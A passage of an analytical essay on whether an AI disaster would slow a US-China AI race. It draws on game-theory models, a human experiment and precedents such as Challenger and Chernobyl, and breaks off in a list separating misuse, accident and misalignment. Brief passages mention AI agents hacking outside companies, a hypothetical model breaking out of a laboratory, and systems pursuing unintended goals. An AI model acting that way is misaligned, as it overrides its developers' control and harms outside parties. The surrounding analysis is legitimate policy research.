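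The model doesn't include accidents before the finish, but one could matter by changing the size of the lead. An accident that set back the leading country would shrink its lead. If the lead fell from 0.3 to 0.15, with enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the risk of disaster would rise from 40 to 70 percent. An accident that set back the trailing country would widen the lead and allow the leader to be more careful.

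An accident could also change how much each government fears the other's victory. If Beijing concluded that Washington had recklessly endangered the world, or Washington suspected sabotage, that fear would grow and both would have more reason to cut corners on safety.

The model's main weakness for this purpose is that each team chooses its safety level only once, whereas governments could respond to an accident, and to each other's responses, for months or years.

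### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, deals with the end of a race between two governments. Either could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. The government that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

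- V, the value of a working AGI, which tends to grow as the technology improves
- I, the leader's investment
- S, the follower's share of the value, which is zero if the winner takes everything
- π, the chance that the system is safe
- D, the cost of a catastrophe to each government

| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Leader | (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I |
| Follower | SπV − (1 − π)D |

If the system is safe, the leader gets most of the value and the follower gets the rest. Only the leader pays for the investment, whether or not the system is safe. Both lose D if it fails, so the expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both rows.

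A government deploys as soon as it would rather lead than follow. Tan finds the value of AGI at which this happens by setting the payoffs from leading and following equal. The catastrophe term is on both sides and cancels, so the threshold, I/((1 − 2S)π), does not depend on D. A government that holds back will suffer the same catastrophe if its rival's system fails, so the size of the catastrophe gives it no reason to hold back.

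The leader expects to gain from deploying only if the value of AGI exceeds a second threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which, unlike the first, rises with D. When the first threshold is lower than the second, the range between them is what Tan calls the "suicide region". In this range, each government expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose even more if the other goes first. A larger D widens the range.

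Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a government can preserve the peace by holding its fire, so it has more reason to wait when war would be more destructive. A government that waits in the AGI race gets no such protection.

Tan therefore claims that warning shots will not slow the race. If an AI trading agent crashed the world's markets, or a system managing a power grid cut off hospitals to balance the load, governments might raise their estimates of D, but D does not affect the threshold. Tan allows an exception for a disaster severe enough to make governments change the payoffs. They could require developers to post a large deposit that they would lose if they deployed a system without independent safety certification, or they could agree to share the winnings.

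### Whose safety the accident discredits

An accident can also change a government's estimate of π, the chance that a system is safe, and the equations then give very different results. The table applies Tan's formulas to invented numbers, starting from a winner-take-all race (S = 0) with an investment of 10, a 0.6 chance of safety and a loss of 50 for each side in a catastrophe.

| What changes after the accident | Value at which a government deploys first | Value at which deployment pays |
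|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7 | 50 |
| Estimated cost of a catastrophe rises to 80 | 16.7 | 70 |
| Estimated chance of safety falls to 0.3 for both sides | 33.3 | 150 |
| Estimated chance of safety falls to 0.5 for the rival only | 8.3 | 50 |

The second row shows Tan's case, in which governments learn that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought but still deploy at the same point as before.

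In the third row, the accident makes both governments doubt both countries' systems. The threshold doubles, because a prize that is half as likely has to be twice as large to justify the investment. If the value of AGI doubled every year, the accident would delay deployment by a year but not halt it.

In the last row, the government believes the accident has no bearing on its own system. It still gives that system a 0.6 chance of being safe but now gives its rival's only 0.5. The catastrophe terms no longer cancel, because the government now thinks catastrophe is more likely if its rival deploys first. The threshold becomes (I − D(π for itself − π for its rival))/(π for itself), which is (10 − 50 × 0.1)/0.6, or 8.3. On the same assumption about growth, the government deploys a year earlier. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", since the government believes it is protecting the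 world from a more careless competitor.

The size of the feared catastrophe also matters here, because the more a government fears AI, the more it wants to develop it before a rival it considers reckless. If the same government also raised its estimate of D from 50 to 80, the threshold would fall from 8.3 to 3.3.

This can happen even if a government accepts that its own developers have a problem. Suppose it cuts its estimate for the foreign system from 0.6 to 0.4 and for its own from 0.6 to 0.5. Its threshold still falls from 16.7 to 10. To keep the threshold at 16.7, it would have to lower the estimate for its own system to 0.45, a cut three-quarters as large as the one for the foreign system. The third of the five premises behind a halt, that the government judges its own systems to share the fault, is therefore not enough unless it judges that they share nearly all of it.

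The accident could slow the country where it happened while speeding up its rival. If that country's government lowered its estimate of its own developers' chance of safety to 0.5 but kept its estimate for the rival's at 0.6, its threshold would rise to 30.

Tan also assumes that a catastrophe would harm both countries equally and leaves unequal harm for later research. The algebra extends easily to a case where a failed system would inflict a loss of 50 on the country that deployed it but only 10 on the other. With the other starting values unchanged, the value of AGI at which a government would deploy first rises from 16.7 to 43.3. A government is more reluctant to deploy when the harm would fall mainly on its own country, because it can avoid most of that harm by letting the other side take the risk. A contained disaster might therefore make a rival more cautious than a global one would,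 provided the rival believed that its own system could fail in the same way.

Sharing the winnings also weakens the incentive to race. If the follower could count on a quarter of AGI's value, the threshold would double to 33.3, as it does when both governments lose half their confidence in safety. With an equal split, neither government would have any reason to rush. But an accident does not by itself make the winner more willing to share.

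### When stopping lowers the danger

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a longer stretch of the race and find more room for restraint. They model two profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (as fast as it can go) and change it at any time.

The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. It is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold, becomes positive once the frontier passes it, and may keep rising as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

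Whether the firms race or pace themselves depends on the hazard level, the speed of safety progress (g), and how much profit a firm gains from its own capability (α) and loses from its competitor's (β). The last column uses g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, taken from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations.

| Hazard | Stable outcome | Range in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
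| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

When the hazard is low, either firm can gain by breaking away from joint pacing, whatever the other firm does. It takes the lead and earns more, and the danger is small enough to make that worthwhile.

When the hazard is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because the leading firm does better by slowing down even if its competitor never does. It can slow down until the frontier is back at the safety threshold, stay there for a while and then resume. It loses part of its lead but avoids the danger in the meantime.

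Between the two cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the competitor always races. The leader would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it paced itself while the competitor caught up, and 0.3448 if it raced at once. It therefore races, although the difference is only about 1.5 percent. If the competitor would also pace itself once they were level, the leader would do better to slow down.

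The disagreement with Tan comes from a different assumption about whether a competitor lowers the danger it faces by stopping. In Tan's model it does not, because if one government declines to deploy, the other deploys at that moment with the same chance of failure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the frontier has advanced. When the leader pauses, the frontier stands still and safety research starts to catch up, even if the follower is still racing. Pausing therefore makes the leader somewhat safer until the follower draws level.

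Tan's assumption fits the last days of a race, when both sides have finished systems waiting for release, better than a race in which the rival needs another year of work. Tan accepts this in discussing verification, noting that a government that could reliably confirm its rival was far from deploying could ignore the threat and wait until deployment was worthwhile. An accident that visibly stopped one country's developers might give a rival that confidence. The rival could then use the time for safety work or to pull further ahead.

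Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that both firms share a single safety threshold is a weakness, because a careless follower with a weaker model could cause a disaster that a careful leader would have avoided. If so, the leader would gain less safety by pausing.

### What an accident would change

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no warning shots. The firms know the hazard from the start, and the only disaster is the one that ends the game. But one could add an accident that leads both sides to raise their estimates of the hazard, which would favour pacing. In the illustration above, raising the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 would make pacing possible, and raising it to 1.2 would make racing unstable.

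Faster safety research would lower both cutoffs. If the hazard were constant above the safety threshold and safety advanced at 90 percent of a racing firm's speed, they would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. An accident might then change a government's choice even if it raised the estimated hazard only slightly. More patient governments would also be more inclined to pace, so a leader worried about the next election might react less to an accident than one planning for decades.

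However, learning that AI is more dangerous does not always favour restraint in this model. If the frontier is too far above the safety threshold, the firms race even when they would have paced themselves from a safer starting point. They prefer to carry on because safety would take so long to catch up, and during the pause they would lose growth while still running a risk from their existing systems. A disaster could therefore lead governments to pause if it revealed that safety research was a little behind, but could persuade them that pausing was pointless if it revealed that the research was far behind.

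A country's incentive to stop also depends on its position in the race. A follower does not lower the danger by stopping, because the leader sets the frontier. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and both firms slow down only then. If American developers were ahead and the accident happened in the United States, Beijing would have good reason to keep going until it caught up, even if it took the danger seriously. If the accident happened in China instead, Washington could reduce the danger by pausing, but its lead would shrink.

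Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide a new model until they deploy it. In the middle range of hazard, each firm paces itself because it expects its rival to start racing if it cheats. When models are hidden, the rival notices too late. If safety advances at half of full speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone reacts. Pacing therefore survives in this range only if the delay is short enough. At a high hazard, both pacing and racing can survive any delay.

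Governments might find it easier to slow down than these firms do. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted harm to society. A government has to care at least somewhat about its citizens' lives. But it may also value military superiority more than a firm values profit, which would make slowing down harder.

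Mutual restraint is also possible in a simpler model. Tan summarises a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in which two players choose between developing AGI safely and racing. When the first-mover advantage outweighs the harm from misalignment (AGI pursuing aims its developers did not intend), the players are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. When the harm outweighs the advantage, each player does best to hold back if it expects the other to, so mutual restraint becomes stable.

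On that account, a severe enough accident could change the game the governments are playing. It would not guarantee restraint, because each player in such a game normally still prefers to race if it expects the other to. Tan replies that the RAND study describes players deciding whether to start a race, whereas the AGI race has already begun and each side expects the other to speed up. This is a fair objection to using the study as a forecast, but a government that is already racing can still change its mind, and a disaster is one of the few events that might make both governments reconsider at the same time.

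*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI races in general. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. The usual calculation leaves out this second effect because it treats the opponent's choice as fixed. If a government sped up after an accident abroad, it might provoke the country that had the accident into resuming sooner.

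### One laboratory's restraint against a common rule

The country that had the disaster might stop on its own, at least for a while. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how competitors would respond if one of three AI laboratories slowed down alone. In this model, every laboratory's research adds to the danger, so when one slows down, everyone is somewhat safer but still faces the danger from the others.

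The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each of the three laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. When all three spend 50 percent, the race takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they followed a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, each would spend 0.06 percent, the race would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

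The laboratories race much faster than they would jointly choose because each bears only a third of the danger it adds and hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving first. Each tries to arrive a month earlier, even though none would have a better chance of the prize if all three did so. A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require.

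The table compares what happens when one laboratory cuts its research share with what happens when all three do.

| Research share after the cut | Competitors' share if one laboratory cuts alone | Chance of catastrophe, one laboratory | Chance of catastrophe, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even when one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the others slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves.

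When one laboratory drops out of the race, its competitors can slow down a little, contrary to what people who fear unilateral restraint usually predict. They are more likely to win anyway and gain less from each month saved. But after one laboratory cuts back slightly, the others speed up if the prize is small enough compared with what every survivor keeps. With only two laboratories, Gan's formula implies that when one cuts back, the other always slows down somewhat. If the United States and China behaved like two such laboratories and one stopped after an accident, the other would slow down but not halt.

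The figures are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that laboratories spend 50 percent on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the common rule would lower it to about 4 percent, so there would be less to gain from coordination. The model also fixes each laboratory's speed for the whole race, so it does not show how a competitor would react to an accident halfway through.

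Gan also finds that laboratories offset part of any safety improvement by racing faster. If safety research became a quarter more productive, laboratories would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent, instead of to 63 percent at the old speed. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

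A government that reviews a foreign accident, fixes the fault behind it and resumes work may become confident enough to go faster, which would cancel part of the fix's benefit. Economists call this risk compensation.

### Leaders and laggards

How far one country trails the other can affect its incentives as much as the danger does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state will deploy a risky technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In the model, a laggard that is fairly close behind a very hostile rival cuts corners in the hope of taking the lead. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

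In the second case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it has less need to gamble once it is level. If an accident stopped the leader for long enough to let the laggard draw level, the world might become safer for a time. But the laggard might gamble more if the accident set it back a little.

*Racing to the Precipice* gives the opposite result, because there a smaller lead always means less safety. The results differ because the leader in that model cuts safety when a competitor is close behind, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* the laggard cuts corners because it is losing. Both could happen in the same race, so an accident that narrows the gap could make the race either safer or more dangerous.

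An accident also reveals how capable the country's systems are. Suppose a model broke out of a well-defended laboratory using methods outsiders didn't know it had. A rival government would learn that the developer was both careless and further ahead than outsiders had thought. A clumsy failure might instead show that a feared competitor was weaker than it looked.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that learning about rivals' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. On balance, races are safer when everyone knows everyone's capabilities, except when even a small lead makes victory very likely. Many people in Washington and Beijing believe the AI race is like this. If they are right,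 a detailed public account of an accident could make the race more dangerous by showing how close the competitors are, even if it helped engineers fix the fault.

States can sometimes avoid this through a pact. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model by Stafford and Trager, describes one in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both comply because breaking the pact would leave them worse off. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small, so an accident that changed the gap could make a pact possible or destroy an existing one.

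### People in a simulated race

Race models assume that people calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play such a game for money. They recruited participants online and paired them as heads of competing technology companies.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. Against a safe opponent, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 points and a safe choice earned 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which players split if they tied.

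A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players could see each other's earlier choices, progress and accumulated risk.

Players made unsafe choices about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 percent or 90 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90 percent. Players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The group with a maximum of 10 percent did differ from the other two. Judging by the statistics, it chose unsafe development more often, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

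Players seem to have matched their opponents more than they responded to the size of the risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round onwards. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, after adjusting for the player's own last choice and position in the race.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this result was barely statistically significant. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another. The researchers examined the opponent's behaviour and the race position only after their original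 predictions had failed, so both results need testing in a new experiment.

The setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the catastrophe in the race models ruins both sides. Tan's equations imply that a private risk should deter unsafe development more than a shared one. It is therefore discouraging that people still took the risk so often, even at 90 percent, though they were playing for small sums and could not harm anyone else.

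Setbacks in the game also came only at the end, so no player saw an opponent suffer one and then had to decide whether to continue. A future experiment could add a visible accident halfway through and vary how the affected player responds. If people match their opponents, as they appeared to do here, a competitor might become more careful if the affected player switched to safe development, but would probably carry on as before if the affected player did, however bad the accident was.

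## When a rival's disaster is an opportunity

Accidents in space launch, nuclear power and passenger aircraft have slowed down one country and given its competitors a chance to overtake it. Some competitors won a lot of business, but the accidents caused much less of that gain than the timing suggests. A government deciding whether to halt AI development after a rival's disaster would know of these precedents, and so would the rival.

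### Ariane and Long March after Challenger

From 1965 to 1981 the United States launched every commercial satellite in the world, according to Clapp's *The US Commercial Space Launch Program and the Department of Defense Dilemma* (1994). It then relied on the space shuttle for most of its launch business and began closing the production lines for its older rockets. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months.

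The older rockets could not take over from the shuttle. A Titan exploded that April, and a Delta failed in May, which also grounded the Atlas because its design was similar (Behrens 2006, *Space Launch Vehicles*). Many satellites would only fit the shuttle anyway.

The obvious beneficiary was Ariane, a European rocket sold by the French-led company Arianespace. It had won half of the world's satellite launch business even before the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Satellite-Orbiter Falters and Is Destroyed*. Arianespace offered to launch eight more satellites by the end of 1988 for customers who could no longer use the shuttle. One day at the end of May, its chairman announced that it had filled all eight places for more than $350 million. That night, an Ariane's third stage failed to ignite, and controllers blew up the rocket with its satellite. Ariane did not fly again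 until September 1987, so it was grounded for about half as long as the shuttle. In 1986 the world launched three commercial communications satellites, 15 fewer than the year before, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World space powers emerge from 1986 slump*.

Arianespace gained more from President Reagan's order in August 1986 to take the shuttle out of most commercial work, because the shuttle's customers then had to switch permanently to other rockets. By Clapp's figures, Ariane launched 48 of the 74 commercial satellites that went up from 1988 to 1992, while American rockets launched 19, Japanese rockets five and Chinese rockets two.

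Ariane's share therefore rose from about 50 percent before the accident to 65 percent afterwards. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that Ariane made most of its gains while the shuttle was still flying. Marshall Kaplan, an American launch consultant, called the accident "one of the big reasons" for Ariane's success in Via Satellite's *Columbia's Satellite Impact Limited* (2003). ESA's *The Ariane 'success' story* (2010) says that the accident and America's reliance on the shuttle helped Ariane, but also credits steady support from European governments. Clapp thinks Ariane's own advantages are enough to explain its lead. The rocket came in 16 configurations to suit different satellites, its prices were low, and it flew from near the equator, where a rocket needs less energy to reach the orbit that most communications satellites use.

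Clapp also found that customers did not withdraw satellites from upcoming flights even when a launch company had suffered several failures in a row. This suggests that the Americans lost business mainly because they had too few rockets to sell, and much less because the accident had destroyed customers' trust. They won back some of that business once private companies began selling Delta, Atlas and Titan launches. Schwartz (1991) told Congress that these rockets had contracts for about a third of the commercial launches scheduled into the mid-1990s. Kaplan said in 2003 that the United States had never made up the lost ground, but SpaceX has since done so.

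China tried to exploit the same shortage by marketing its Long March rockets abroad from 1986, but it gained far less. The Australian satellite company Aussat first approached the Chinese that year, when it found no other suitable rocket available, according to *The international trade in launch services* (van Fenema, 1999). In a declassified memo, *China's Space Program*, the CIA put China's prices at least 15 percent below those of its American and European competitors. The CIA expected China to earn as much as $500 million a year by the mid-1990s and to use some of the money to build better ballistic missiles.

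But American companies built most of the satellites, or parts of them, so China needed American export licences to launch them. Washington attached conditions to the first licences, which it granted in 1988. *China's Space Program* (Smith 1998) reports that China agreed to launch no more than nine international satellites between 1989 and 1994, and to charge prices "on a par" with other countries'. The United States suspended the licences after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989 and withheld others in disputes over missile sales. A country that suffers a disaster can limit what a rival gains from it if it controls something the rival needs. The United States has similar leverage over China in AI because it restricts exports of advanced chips, although Chinese companies have been working to replace them.

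These competitors had little reason to think that Challenger's fault threatened them. A rubber seal in one of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters had failed, and Ariane carried no crew. Europe did see a similar danger in Hermes, a small crewed shuttle it was planning, and redesigned it so that astronauts could escape. The Soviet Union, America's main rival in space, launched the first part of its Mir space station three weeks after the accident and flew its own shuttle, without a crew, in 1988.

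### Who gained from the reactor accidents

The Soviet Union lost reactor sales because of Chernobyl, but its competitors picked up few of them. Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria dropped or suspended plans for more Soviet reactors around 1990, and East Germany's plants closed. The American company Westinghouse won work supplying fuel and control systems for an unfinished Soviet-designed plant at Temelín in what is now the Czech Republic. But the market for new reactors had shrunk for everyone, and the fall of communism probably hurt Soviet exports at least as much as the accident did.

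Russia later became the largest exporter of reactors, and China became the largest builder. According to the International Energy Agency, construction began on 52 reactors between 2017 and 2024, of which 25 had Chinese designs, 23 had Russian designs, and four had designs from other countries. These figures alone don't show that China and Russia took over an industry that democracies had abandoned out of fear after Fukushima.

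The dates don't support this very well. China already accounted for about two-thirds of the reactors begun in 2009 and 2010, before the accident. Some of those used American or French designs, and the main change afterwards was that China switched to its own. China has also exported very few reactors. Pakistan is the only foreign country where Chinese companies have built nuclear power plants, and they began building there in the 1990s.

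Russia's reactor exports owe more to financing than to accidents elsewhere. It lent Bangladesh about 90 percent of the cost of its first nuclear plant and Egypt about 85 percent. Ten months before the Fukushima accident, it agreed to build, own and operate a plant in Turkey. It can also supply fuel and take it back after use, which appeals to countries with no nuclear industry. Western companies struggled because their projects ran years late and far over budget. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after huge cost overruns on four reactors in Georgia and South Carolina.

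After Fukushima, Japan kept trying to sell reactors abroad while most of its own stood idle. Lithuanians voted against a Japanese-built plant in 2012, partly because of safety fears. Japanese projects in Turkey and Britain later collapsed, mainly over cost and financing. The accidents probably contributed to Russia's and China's dominance by reducing orders in Western countries, which left suppliers there out of practice. But nobody has shown that this effect was large, and China suspended approvals for new reactors after Fukushima even though it had the chance to pull further ahead.

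### China and the Boeing 737 MAX

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. In both cases, software relying on a faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. China's aviation regulator grounded the model on March 11, before any other national regulator did and before investigators had established the cause of the second crash. Chinese airlines had nearly 100 of the planes, about a quarter of those in service.

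China had reasons other than safety to act. It was in a trade war with the United States, Boeing was America's largest exporter, and China's state-owned COMAC was developing a competing airliner, the C919. Two weeks later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Paris, China agreed to buy 300 planes from Boeing's European competitor, Airbus.

Safety concerns are nevertheless enough to explain the grounding. Two nearly new planes of the same type had crashed in similar circumstances, and investigations later proved the Chinese regulator right. Indonesia grounded its planes the same day as China, and Singapore, Australia and Britain followed on March 12, although none of them had a competing airliner to promote. The US regulator said on March 12 that it saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one the next day. Neither Airbus nor the C919's maker could have replaced the grounded planes, because Airbus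 had sold out its production years ahead and the C919 was four years from its first commercial flight.

China's delay in letting the 737 MAX fly again is harder to explain. The United States cleared the plane in November 2020 and the European Union in January 2021. China approved Boeing's changes in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The pandemic had reduced air travel in China, so the airlines had little need for the plane, and the regulator had asked for further changes. But relations with Washington were bad throughout, and the delay gave Beijing something to bargain with. China probably grounded the plane for safety reasons and kept it grounded partly for commercial and diplomatic ones.

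China stopped flying an American airliner but kept developing its own, the C919. Grounding Boeing's plane only required accepting that something was wrong with it. China didn't have to decide whether the C919 had similar faults or worry about falling behind, since grounding a competitor's plane could only help COMAC. After an AI disaster in the United States, Beijing could just as easily ban American models, most of which are not available in China anyway. Washington could respond to a Chinese disaster by banning the Chinese open-weight models that American companies run. Either ban might be sensible, but it wouldn't slow the developers in the country that imposed it.

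### What each side thinks a slowdown would give away

American officials already treat a one-sided pause as a defeat. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Politicians have used the same argument against measures lighter than a pause. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress that the United States would lose the race to China without it, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Congress did not adopt the ban.

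Many people at American laboratories fear the technology but reason about competitors in much the same way. The employees' petition for pacing says that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reports.

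Chinese leaders speak less openly about a pause. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, but that China must also face up to its shortcomings and redouble its efforts. At Davos that January, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had said that drivers cannot accelerate with confidence unless they can rely on their brakes, a view in which safety measures allow a country to go faster. Neither statement suggests that Beijing would stop because an American model had failed.

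By late 2026, the best publicly released Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones. The American lead may be longer than that, because the leading laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than the GPT-6 Astra it had just put on sale, had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A Chinese official planning around an American pause therefore could not be sure how far behind China was.

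Abiri argues that abandoning oversight to get ahead isn't worth it, because a country would sacrifice lasting safety for a short-lived lead. According to figures from 2024 and early 2025, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. The same argument applies to a rival hoping to profit from a disaster. It might take the lead while the stricken country stood still, but that country could catch up quickly once it resumed. However, past leads may have been short because none was large enough to matter, and the feedback loop expected from automated AI research could make even a few months' lead last.

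Overtaking is also harder than catching up. A follower can study the leader's products and published methods and avoid its dead ends. If the leader stops for a year, the follower has nothing new to copy, so Chinese progress might slow near the point where the Americans stopped.

In a pause, American officials would worry about the stock market as well as China. Roughly 40 percent of the market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so even a joint halt could cost American investors a great deal of money.

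### Pressing the stricken country to stop

A rival that took the danger seriously might decide that only the stricken country had to stop. After Chernobyl, Western governments kept their own reactors running but pressed for the closure of the Soviet-designed ones they considered most dangerous. Ukraine agreed in 1995 to shut the Chernobyl plant in return for Western aid, and closed the last reactor there in 2000. The European Union made closing the Ignalina plant a condition of Lithuania's membership and helped pay for the closure. The pressure worked because Ukraine and Lithuania were much weaker than those applying it and wanted aid or membership from them. Neither the United States nor China has that kind of leverage over the other.

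*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Rivals would fear that the project might succeed and leave them powerless, or that its developers might lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argues that the threat of sabotage could deter states from racing recklessly.

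A disaster would strengthen the second reason, because it would show that the country where it happened could lose control. If that country stopped, its rival would have little reason for sabotage. If it carried on, the rival might decide that waiting was too dangerous. The race models in the previous section also suggest that a government will hurry to finish first if it considers only its rival's systems unsafe.

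Sabotage would be a poor way to reduce the danger. It might disable the safeguards that contain a dangerous model, and the country that had the accident might suspect an attack even when there had been none. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so even a mistaken fear could provoke an attack. He considers three ways to prevent one: protecting AI facilities, threatening to retaliate, and offering reassurance, for example by being open about the programme or sharing technology. Threats work badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it. An open and verifiable stop would probably be the strongest reassurance a country could give after an accident.

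### Why the rival may never have to choose

If a country that suffered an AI disaster expected its rival to use a pause to gain ground, it would have a strong reason not to pause, or to keep the pause short. If it kept going, the rival would have even less reason to stop. Most discussions of such a warning shot instead start by assuming that the stricken country has stopped, then ask whether its rival would follow.

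A small example comes from 2026, when OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents hacked into outside companies. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in. The pause was too short for any competitor to gain much from it, or to conclude that OpenAI had stopped competing.

The United States could ground the shuttle for 32 months because the most it stood to lose to Ariane was its satellite business. Bessent's remark suggests that the present American government sees the stakes in AI quite differently. He ruled out a pause before any disaster had happened.

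A rival that wanted the stricken country to stop could weaken this expectation by promising, before or immediately after a disaster, not to use a pause to overtake it. The stricken country would need to be able to check that the rival was keeping its promise. The rival could make the promise more easily if its own experts were already worried.

### When the danger would outweigh the opportunity

A long stop offers an ambitious rival more, but it also makes restraint less risky for a rival whose main fear is losing. Suppose China were six months behind, and the United States stopped for three months while China continued at full speed. China would halve the gap but would still be behind when the Americans resumed. If the United States stopped for two years, China could draw level in six months and would then have another 18 in which to build a lead or to work on safety without being overtaken.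 But it would have to know in advance that the stop would last, and it could not learn that from the end date of an official review.

The rival would also have to believe that the same fault threatened its own systems. Europe kept launching Ariane but redesigned Hermes because it would carry a crew. In AI, if the rival's own tests reproduced the fault, it would matter most in a model the rival was about to use widely. Continuing would then risk a second disaster at home, and any lead gained might be worth little if the rival's systems were too unreliable to use.

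The condition about the value of the lead is the hardest of these to meet. A government might give up some sales of AI services to avoid a disaster on its own territory, as it might give up satellite launches. But if it believed that the first country to automate AI research would dominate all the others, it would accept a far greater risk. To halt, its leaders would have to conclude that a system they could not control would not give them that dominance, however early they built it.

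## How misuse, accident and misalignment would look from abroad

A rival government's response to an AI disaster would depend heavily on what kind of disaster it thought had happened. If criminals had used an AI system as a weapon, the natural response would be to catch them and keep such systems away from other criminals. If engineers had set the system up badly, the response would be to improve the engineering. The disaster would count most directly against building more powerful AI if the system had done something its developers would have forbidden.

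Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI dangers by who or what is mainly responsible. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and the system may work exactly as designed. In misalignment, people mean well but the system pursues goals they did not intend. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as worsening every kind of danger. A foreign government, however, has good reason to treat accidents as a separate category, because the remedy for them requires much less sacrifice than a halt.

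An outside government could tell the three apart by asking what would have happened if one thing had been different:

1. Suppose everyone using the system had meant well. If that would have prevented the harm, it was a misuse disaster.
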